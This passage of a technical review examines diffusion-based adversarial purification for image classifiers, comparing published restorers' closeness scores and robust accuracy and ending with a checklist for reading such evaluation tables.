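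Real photographs are thought to vary along comparatively few dimensions. Liu and Wei cite estimates of about 30 for CIFAR-100, which is closely related to CIFAR-10, and 45 for ImageNet. Changing an image along the high-variance directions turns it into another realistic image and keeps it on the manifold of normal images, while changes along the low-variance directions move it off the manifold and towards static.

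Suppose 40 of the 3,072 directions have a variance of 1, the others have a variance of 0.01, and h is 0.001. Each step multiplies a difference by 0.999 along the manifold and by 0.9 off it. After 100 steps, about 90% of an on-manifold difference remains, while an off-manifold one has practically vanished. (These are the settings of Liu and Wei's simulation, except that they list 0.01 as the standard deviation. Each step would then make off-manifold differences nine times larger, so they presumably meant the variance.)

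A random perturbation has about 11% of its length in the 40 on-manifold directions, so its overall compression rate would be about 0.10. If an attacker used only those directions, the rate for the same restorer would be about 0.90.

Liu and Wei followed a random perturbation through a real diffusion model and saw a similar pattern, with strong compression in the early steps and little towards the end. The details differed systematically from the Gaussian prediction, so Liu and Wei conclude that real images are probably not Gaussian close to the manifold.

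### How well compression predicts accuracy

The table compares predicted and measured accuracy. The ImageNet rows include two other samplers, VPSDE and DPM-20.

| Data and sampler | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured fixed-randomness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10, DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-10, reverse-only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
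| ImageNet, DDPM | 0.147 | 42.2% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet, VPSDE | 0.165 | 38.0% | – |
| ImageNet, DPM-20 | 0.337 | 0.5% | – |

On CIFAR-10, the predictions rank the samplers correctly and are off by at most six points. In the only comparison available for ImageNet, the prediction is off by almost 13 points. The true gap could be larger, because the measured figure relies on the identity approximation, which tends to overstate accuracy. The runs may also have used different settings, since clean accuracy was 73.6% in the prediction and 68.5% in the attack test. Liu and Wei present their ImageNet predictions as something for future work to test.

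The larger errors have the sign one would expect from the Gaussian model, because the compression rate is an average over random noise, whereas an attacker looks for the directions that shrink least. Suppose a restorer erased every change to a CIFAR-10 image except along the single direction that best fools the classifier. Random noise has very little of its length in any one direction, so the measured rate would be about 0.02 and the predicted accuracy close to clean accuracy, but an attack along that direction would pass through in full. A low compression rate is therefore no substitute for testing with an adaptive attack, particularly when the designer has tuned the restorer to lower the rate.

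The evidence also comes from only one research group and two data sets, with one classifier per data set, and the accuracy curve covers only CIFAR-10. All 15 points on the curve use the same diffusion model. For each sampler, more steps lower the rate and raise accuracy, so anything else that changes steadily with the number of steps would also appear to predict accuracy. The comparison between samplers is more informative, but it covers only three.

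The distance measurements are more reliable because they are simple averages that hardly varied with the type of attack. Liao and colleagues' logit-trained denoiser, a very different kind of restorer, also led to more correct labels while increasing the pixel distance from the originals.

### Maps of how restorers respond

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, also compares restored images with R(x) instead of x. Its researchers mapped the response of each restorer, pixel value by pixel value:

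1. Restore a clean image ten times and average the results, to get a baseline.
2. Move every value of the clean image up or down by 16/255 at random, restore the result ten times, and average again.
3. Repeat this for five random patterns, and subtract the baseline from each average.

They called a location "purified" if all five differences were within 2/255 of zero. A location was "smooth" if all five were further from zero than that and had the same sign, even though the random changes had gone both up and down. Every other location was "sensitive", meaning that an attacker could still use it.

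The maps contained many smooth locations and few purified ones, so the researchers concluded that restorers rarely reverse a perturbation. Even at a purified location, the restorer has recovered only its usual output for the clean image, which may be far from the original.

This agrees with Liu and Wei's account in outline, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers judged the maps by eye, without percentages, and used random changes instead of attacks. Ten restorations may also be too few for diffusion restorers. In Liu and Wei's CIFAR-10 measurements, a single restoration typically differed from the average by about 15 brightness steps per value. An average of ten would still be off by about 5 steps, more than twice the threshold. An error in the baseline shifts all five differences in the same direction, so it could make a location look smooth when the restorer had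 removed the perturbation. The deterministic restorers in the study, such as JPEG and the averaging filter, do not have this problem.

### When the image drifts too far

Distance still matters, because a large enough change alters what the picture shows. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "purification error" for a restored image that ends up in the wrong class. In their example, data cluster around +1 and −1. A sample starts at +1, noise pushes it past zero, and the denoising steps then move it to −1.

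The risk grows quickly with the noise. If the denoising is deterministic and the clusters are narrow and equally common, any noisy value below zero ends at −1. A sample from +1 then goes to the wrong cluster 2% of the time when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, 16% of the time at 1 and 31% at 2. The compression rate would still be low when this happens, because with the same random numbers nearly all the close neighbours of the original would also end at −1 and get the same wrong label. Liu and Wei therefore require high clean accuracy at the anchor point as well as strong compression around it.

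Photographs lose content in the same way. In Nguyen and colleagues' reconstructions of a panda, an ordinary diffusion restorer lost the bamboo stick at a noise level of 4 and the animal's recognisable shape at 16.

The paper's own method, *NADD*, uses heavy noise but steers the denoising towards a target near the incoming image. The target lies in a random direction from that image, at a distance drawn between κ_min and κ_max, which were 0.75 and 1.0 in the main experiments. The steering stops before the denoising ends. This allowed noise levels up to 16 on CIFAR-10 with little loss of clean accuracy, and robust accuracy improved up to that level.

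When they let the steering continue to the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the restorer rebuilt the attack. The compression rate helps to explain why. Suppose a developer improves a restorer's closeness score by mixing 20% of the incoming image into the output:

R′(x) = 0.8 · R(x) + 0.2 · x

For DDPM on CIFAR-10, this would reduce the average distance to the original from 3.64 to 3.13 or less. But the mixture also copies 20% of every perturbation, so the compression rate would rise from 0.231 to between about 0.27 and 0.39, depending on how closely the copied part aligns with the part that had already survived. If the relation in Liu and Wei's data still held, accuracy would fall from 23.7% to between about 2% and 13%. This fits the earlier finding that GDMP lost most of its protection when its output was pulled towards the incoming image.

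Stopping the steering earlier protected against this but lowered clean accuracy, because the image could drift further. Moving the target further away had a similar drawback. As κ_max increased, robust accuracy rose and then fell, with the best results at κ_max values between 0.4 and 1.0. Above 1.0, clean accuracy also fell.

Nguyen and colleagues also support the minimum distance with a theorem, but it is too weak to justify their settings. With 38 steps, it applies only if κ_min is below about 0.005, but they used 0.75, and it guarantees the minimum with a probability of only about 0.5%. The case for keeping a minimum distance therefore rests on the experiments. Nguyen and colleagues measure that distance from the incoming image, so when the image has been attacked, even the target's distance from the clean original can differ from the measured value by up to the length of the perturbation.

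## Restoration scores in published work and how to read them

Papers that introduce a restorer often cite the closeness of restored images to the clean originals as evidence that it works. Nie and colleagues judged this by eye, writing that DiffPure's outputs "match the clean images". Later papers give numbers, but their tables often omit details readers need to interpret those numbers.

### The DBLP table

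DBLP, from Huang and colleagues, is a fast diffusion restorer built on the image generator Stable Diffusion. It needs only a few denoising steps and uses a map of the picture's edges to preserve detail. The paper reports the scores below. OSCP is an earlier fast restorer of the same type.

| Row in the table | LPIPS | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.0975 | 26.17 dB | 0.7764 |
| DiffPure | 0.2616 | 24.11 dB | 0.7155 |
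| OSCP | 0.2370 | 24.13 dB | 0.7343 |
| DBLP | 0.1012 | 26.03 dB | 0.7655 |

According to the caption, the first row of the table compares the restored images with the attacked ones. It could be mistaken for the score of the attacked images before restoration, which the table does not include.

The attack budget gives a rough substitute. The paper does not state the budget for this table, but its ImageNet tests use 4/255 and 8/255. Even at 8/255, an attacked image scores at least 30.1 dB, so a restored image at 26.03 dB is at least 1.6 times as far from the original as the attacked image was.

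The missing baseline is probably in the paper that introduced OSCP, *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024), which scored 1,000 ImageNet photographs attacked with a budget of 8/255. Before restoration, the attacked photographs had a PSNR of 34.21 dB, an SSIM of 0.8906 and an LPIPS of 0.1547. All three scores are better than those after restoration with either DiffPure or OSCP. The paper's figures for DiffPure and OSCP match those in the DBLP table to the last digit, which suggests that Huang and colleagues copied them. DBLP's lead of 1.92 dB over DiffPure may therefore come from differences in the photographs or attacks used in the two experiments.

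The unusual first row is still informative, because it places DBLP's outputs slightly closer to the attacked images than to the clean originals. Let r = x̂ − x be the residual perturbation and δ the attack. Then

‖x̂ − x*‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖δ‖² − 2 Σ r_i δ_i

If the left side is smaller than ‖r‖², then Σ r_i δ_i exceeds half of ‖δ‖², so more than half of the perturbation remains along its original direction. With attacked images at 34.21 dB, the share would be about 60%. This is a rough estimate, because it treats average scores as if they described one image and assumes that the damage is unrelated to the attack. But a restorer that had removed the whole attack would normally produce images closer to x than to x*.

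DBLP's accuracy table also combines results from different tests. On ImageNet at 4/255, it lists DiffPure at 42.88% and OSCP at 73.89%. When Lei and colleagues tested both restorers under AutoAttack, DiffPure reached 73.02% and OSCP 74.19%. Their main attacks were probably oblivious to the restorer, since every diffusion restorer stayed within four points of its clean accuracy and the paper describes a separate adaptive test. DBLP's lower figure for DiffPure may therefore come from a stronger attack rather than from DiffPure being a weaker defence than OSCP.

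### Why MANI-Pure and other studies disagree about SSIM

In *MANI-Pure*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) include an unrestored baseline. Their restorer splits the image into bands of coarse and fine patterns and adds relatively more noise to the weak bands, where they found attacks concentrate. It also uses FreqPure, a method from Pei, Ma and colleagues' *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025). At each denoising step, FreqPure copies the strength of the coarse patterns from the incoming image and limits how far their positions can shift.

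In the MANI-Pure table, ordinary DiffPure brings attacked images closer to their originals, whereas two other studies found the opposite.

| Study and images | SSIM, attacked | SSIM, after DiffPure | LPIPS, attacked | LPIPS, after DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, CLIP RN50 | 0.818 | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.211 |
| Huang, Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.820 | 0.834 | 0.440 | 0.211 |
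| Liu and Wei, CIFAR-10 | 0.965 | 0.796 | – | – |
| Lei and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.716 | 0.155 | 0.262 |

On CIFAR-10, the two studies report similar SSIM values for the restored images, 0.834 and 0.796. Their results for the attacked images differ, so the discrepancy between the studies probably comes from those images and not from DiffPure.

A stronger attack can explain only part of the difference. Liu and Wei's attacked images had an average ℓ2 distance of 1.077, and a budget of 8/255 allows at most 1.74, so the squared error could be at most 2.6 times as large. For small errors, the loss of SSIM grows roughly in proportion to the squared error, so it might rise from 0.035 to 0.09. That would give an SSIM of about 0.91, still well above 0.82.

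Image size is a more likely explanation. In a window where the picture has a standard deviation of σ, adding unrelated noise with a standard deviation of s gives an SSIM of about

(2σ² + C₂) / (2σ² + s² + C₂)

With the usual C₂ of 0.0009 and noise of 8/255, the SSIM score is 0.96 where the local standard deviation σ is 0.10, but 0.73 where σ is 0.03, so the same noise lowers the score far more in flat areas. SSIM's usual 11-pixel window spans about a third of the width of a CIFAR-10 image. If someone first enlarges the image to 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of these CLIP models, the window spans less than two original pixels, and most windows are nearly flat.

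The ImageNet figures also suggest that the type of image matters. Lei and colleagues' attacked photographs had almost exactly the same PSNR as Liu and Wei's small images, 34.2 dB, but a lower SSIM (0.891 compared with 0.965).

Huang, Wu and colleagues do not state the image size, the attack or the SSIM settings for this table, so the explanation is unconfirmed. If they attacked enlarged images, they would have had to shrink them for the CIFAR-10 diffusion model, which works at 32 by 32. Shrinking averages many perturbed pixels into one and could remove much of the attack before DiffPure started. A PSNR column would help settle the question, since PSNR does not depend on image size.

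DiffPure's score also depends little on the attack in the two CLIP rows. The attacked images have LPIPS scores of 0.391 and 0.440, but both score 0.211 after restoration. The restored score here seems mostly to measure the damage DiffPure does to any image.

### Feature similarity reported without pixel error

Papers that propose restorers tend to report either pixel and perceptual scores or feature similarity, though Liu and Wei measured both. Pei and colleagues report cosine similarities, measured with CLIP and DINO for both clean and attacked inputs, but not MSE.

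| Restorer | DINO, clean input | DINO, attacked input | CLIP, clean input | CLIP, attacked input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 0.887 | 0.820 | 0.961 | 0.949 |
| REAP | 0.860 | 0.805 | 0.952 | 0.946 |
| FreqPure | 0.917 | 0.877 | 0.972 | 0.956 |

REAP is a diffusion restorer that Lee and Kim proposed in their re-evaluation of DiffPure. Pei and colleagues infer that FreqPure's images are the most similar to the originals because it preserves their content and structure. The ranking supports the claim that they are the most similar, and the support is stronger because two models separate from the defended classifier were used to measure similarity. However, the table has no scores for attacked images before restoration or for unrelated pairs of photographs. The advantage under CLIP is also small, since for attacked inputs FreqPure's features are 17.1° from the original's and DiffPure's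 are 18.4°.

The scores on clean inputs help separate the damage done by restoration from the effect of the surviving attack. DiffPure's DINO score is 0.180 short of a perfect match on attacked images and 0.113 short on clean ones, so nearly two thirds of the shortfall is present without any attack. The share is about two thirds for FreqPure, and about three quarters for DiffPure under CLIP.

*Divide and Conquer* (2025) rejects pixel distance because an adversarial example can be close to its original and still be misclassified. It instead measures distance in the features of the classifier being defended. Its restorer also uses that classifier to decide where to add the most noise, so the same classifier is used both to restore the images and to score them. The small feature distances are useful for diagnosing the method, but they are not independent evidence that it preserves content.

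### Do closer restorers protect better?

In several of these papers, closeness and robust accuracy improve together. In DBLP's tests, a version without its special training had an SSIM of 0.726 and a robust accuracy of 65.1%. Standard training for fast diffusion models raised these to 0.749 and 73.5%, and DBLP's own training raised them to 0.766 and 75.6%. Adding edge maps also improved both scores.

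The results for MANI-Pure follow the same pattern. The table covers CLIP ViT-L/14 on CIFAR-10 under a repeated-step attack of size 8/255. The last column is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

| Restorer | SSIM | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAP | 0.804 | 81.45% | 79.69% | 1.76 |
| DiffPure | 0.834 | 86.52% | 85.55% | 0.97 |
| FreqPure | 0.917 | 91.77% | 90.17% | 1.60 |
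| MANI-Pure | 0.927 | 94.14% | 91.02% | 3.12 |

SSIM, clean accuracy and robust accuracy all rank the four restorers in the same order. The link is plausibly causal, because a restorer that does less damage leaves more images correctly classified before the attack starts, which raises the highest robust accuracy it can reach.

But the last column shows no evidence that closer restoration also protects better against the attack. MANI-Pure's clean accuracy is 7.62 points higher than DiffPure's, but its robust accuracy is only 5.47 points higher. MANI-Pure restored images most closely and lost the most accuracy to the attack, although with 512 test images these small differences may be due to chance. With the smaller CLIP RN50, FreqPure's SSIM was again far higher than DiffPure's, but its robust accuracy was slightly lower (59.38% compared with 59.77%).

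The attack was probably weak as well. Huang, Wu and colleagues used 10 steps and averaged over 10 random draws. They justify the number of steps by showing that more made little difference to the defended models, but this can also happen when an attack has poor gradients. DiffPure's accuracy fell by less than one point in their test, but by more than 40 points under Lee and Kim's attack with a different classifier. If Huang, Wu and colleagues' attack hardly affected the restorers, SSIM matched robust accuracy mainly because it matched clean accuracy.

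#### Gentler processing

Varying the strength of a single restorer is a more direct way to distinguish protection from gentle processing. *Divide and Conquer* lists DiffPure's accuracy at three stopping times on ImageNet and on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos. Stopping earlier should leave the restored image closer to the original.

| Stopping time | SVHN, clean | SVHN, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust |
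|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92.57% | 35.54% | 73.96% | 40.63% |
| 0.3 | 85.74% | 45.12% | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| 0.4 | 73.63% | 43.55% | 61.71% | 41.67% |

Reducing the stopping time from 0.4 to 0.3 improves both clean and robust accuracy, because at 0.4 the restorer destroys too much of the picture. Reducing it again to 0.2 raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy by 8 to 10 points. A developer who tried only two of these times could conclude that gentler restoration is either more or less robust, depending on which two they tried.

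Robust accuracy can also change a great deal while clean accuracy stays almost the same. *PurSAMERE* quotes results for a deterministic diffusion restorer before and after ADDT, which trains the diffusion model further on adversarial examples. Clean accuracy rose from 88.38% to 88.77%, and robust accuracy from 4.98% to 39.16%. Neither result includes a closeness score, but the nearly equal clean accuracies suggest that most of the gain in robust accuracy did not come from the restorer damaging images less.

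Pei and colleagues report a similar case for FreqPure. Its two components together raised robust accuracy from 71.68% to 77.35%, while clean accuracy rose by only 0.40 points. This is better evidence of added protection than the MANI-Pure comparison. However, the test used AutoAttack, which tends to be weak against diffusion restorers. Under their 200-step attack, FreqPure's robust accuracy was 59.39%. They acknowledge that accurate gradients remain hard to compute for such defences.

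#### A counterexample and a probable copying error

REAP's restored images are further from the originals than DiffPure's on both of Pei and colleagues' measures, but REAP has higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack (70.47% compared with 63.60%). Under the 200-step attack, the order appears to reverse, with REAP at 55.82% and DiffPure at 56.84%.

The 56.84% listed for DiffPure is probably a mistake. Lee and Kim measured 46.84%, exactly ten points lower, and the other two figures that Pei and colleagues list for DiffPure match Lee and Kim's results. *Divide and Conquer* and *MANI-Pure* also contain the 56.84% figure. With Lee and Kim's figure, REAP is the more robust restorer under both attacks, although its images are less similar to the originals.

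### When the image is the product

Sometimes people want the restored image itself rather than a label. Closeness to the clean original may then be the goal, but the right measure depends on how they will use the image.

| Task | What has to survive | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Under-display camera photographs | The scene in front of the camera | PSNR and SSIM against a photograph taken without the display; LPIPS for appearance |
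| Automatic image-quality scoring | The correct quality score | Error in the score; people's ratings if they will see the picture |
| Three-dimensional scenes | Accurate views and a manageable model size | PSNR and LPIPS of rendered views; memory use |
| Face recognition | The person's identity | Similarity to the real person and to the impersonated one |
| Image generators trained on one person's photographs | Identity in newly generated pictures | Face similarity in the generated pictures |

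An under-display camera takes photographs through a phone's screen, which dims and scatters the light. Software then repairs the picture, and an attack can make this repair fail. A useful test scores the repaired picture against a photograph taken without the display, once with the attack and once without it. The difference between the two scores measures the harm done by the attack. For a photograph of a document or number plate, PSNR is safer than a perceptual score alone, because the software may invent a digit that looks sharp and plausible. Checking that a person can still read the digits is even safer.

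No-reference image-quality metrics are networks that estimate how good a picture looks without comparing it to the original. An attacker can perturb a picture to inflate its score. *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* (2024) tested restorers against such attacks. For most restorers, a gain score based on the metric's output stayed about the same across images with different SSIM values, so SSIM was a poor guide to how well a restorer protected the metric.

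The study also asked people to compare the restored pictures, and they preferred those from Real-ESRGAN (a network that enlarges and sharpens images), DiffPure-based methods and the restoration network MPRNet. DiffPure is on this list even though its outputs often lie further from the originals than the attacked images do. People can like a picture without having the original to compare it with, so their preference is good evidence of how appealing the restored images look but poor evidence of how close they are to the originals.

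In three-dimensional reconstruction, another program builds a scene from the restored photographs. RemedyGS, for example, protects this step against attacks that exhaust the computer's memory. A blurred photograph could have a good PSNR and keep memory use low but still lead to a poor scene. Experimenters should therefore score views of the finished scene, preferably from camera positions not used to build it, and report memory use separately.

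Lei and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs so that face recognition networks would mistake each person for a chosen target. Without a defence, at most 0.3% of the photographs resisted the attack. After OSCP, between 84.9% and 97.8% did, depending on which of three networks was tested. DBLP reports between 82.4% and 98.8% for the same networks.

These tests count a restoration as successful when the cosine similarity between the restored face and the target face falls below the recognition threshold. A restorer that replaced every face with a stranger's could therefore score well. The tests also need to check that the restored face still matches the original person, using a recognition network that the attacker did not target.

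For image generators, the pictures that matter are the ones generated after restoration. DreamBooth adapts a generator to a few photographs of one person so that it can produce new pictures of them. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (2026) reports that a perturbation called MetaCloak lowered an identity score for the generated pictures from 0.63 to 0.03. A restorer succeeds if the identity score recovers, even if the restored photographs are not especially close to the originals in pixels. People also use such perturbations to prevent others from imitating them, and for them a high score after restoration means that the protection has failed.

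### A checklist applied to one table

The image-quality table from Lei and colleagues includes the baseline that the DBLP table lacks. It covers 1,000 ImageNet photographs at 8/255.

| Images compared with the clean originals | LPIPS | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, unrestored | 0.1547 | 34.21 dB | 0.8906 |
| After OSCP | 0.2370 | 24.13 dB | 0.7343 |
| After DiffPure | 0.2616 | 24.11 dB | 0.7155 |

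1. Compare the restored images with the unrestored baseline. Both restorers made all three scores worse. PSNR fell by about 10 dB, so the restored images were about 3.2 times as far from the originals as the attacked ones. Lei and colleagues conclude that OSCP preserves images better than DiffPure, which the table supports, but neither restorer brought the images closer to the originals.

2. Look for scores on clean inputs. The table has none, so it cannot separate damage from the surviving attack. Even if the whole attack survived at right angles to the damage, it would account for less than a tenth of the squared error. The missing row would probably look much like the rows for restored images.

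3. Look for a random-noise control. An experimenter could add random noise with the same PSNR of 34.21 dB and restore those images too. If they also ended near 24.1 dB, the score would say almost nothing about how the restorer handles adversarial perturbations in particular. Liu and Wei found this pattern for DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

4. Check whether the judge is independent. PSNR and SSIM use no network, but LPIPS does. OSCP is built on Stable Diffusion, whose image encoder and decoder were trained with a perceptual loss of the same kind. Its clearest advantage over DiffPure is in LPIPS, while its PSNR is only 0.02 dB higher. A second perceptual judge would help to show whether the advantage is real.

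5. Ask for the spread as well as the average. If PSNR varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 3 dB, the average over 1,000 of them would have a standard error of about 0.09 dB, several times the 0.02 dB gap. Both restorers processed the same photographs, so the spread of the differences between paired outputs would be more informative still. A list of the worst cases would reveal occasional severe damage that an average can hide.

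6. Split the scores by whether the label was right. If correctly and wrongly labelled outputs both averaged 24.1 dB, PSNR would be no help in predicting errors. If the wrongly labelled ones averaged 20 dB, heavy damage might be causing some of the errors, and a gentler setting could be worth testing. The table gives only one average for each restorer.

7. Find the result of an adaptive attack on the same settings. Lei and colleagues report 59.0% for OSCP and 53.8% for DiffPure with a ResNet-50, using a 10-step attack designed for diffusion restorers. However, DiffPure used 100 noise steps in that test and 250 in the image-quality table, so its two scores describe different defences. The paper also says that OSCP needs no averaging over random draws because its model is deterministic, but the method begins by adding random noise. A stronger test would use the settings from the image-quality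 table, take more attack steps and state how the attack handled both this noise and the edge detector, which has no useful gradient.
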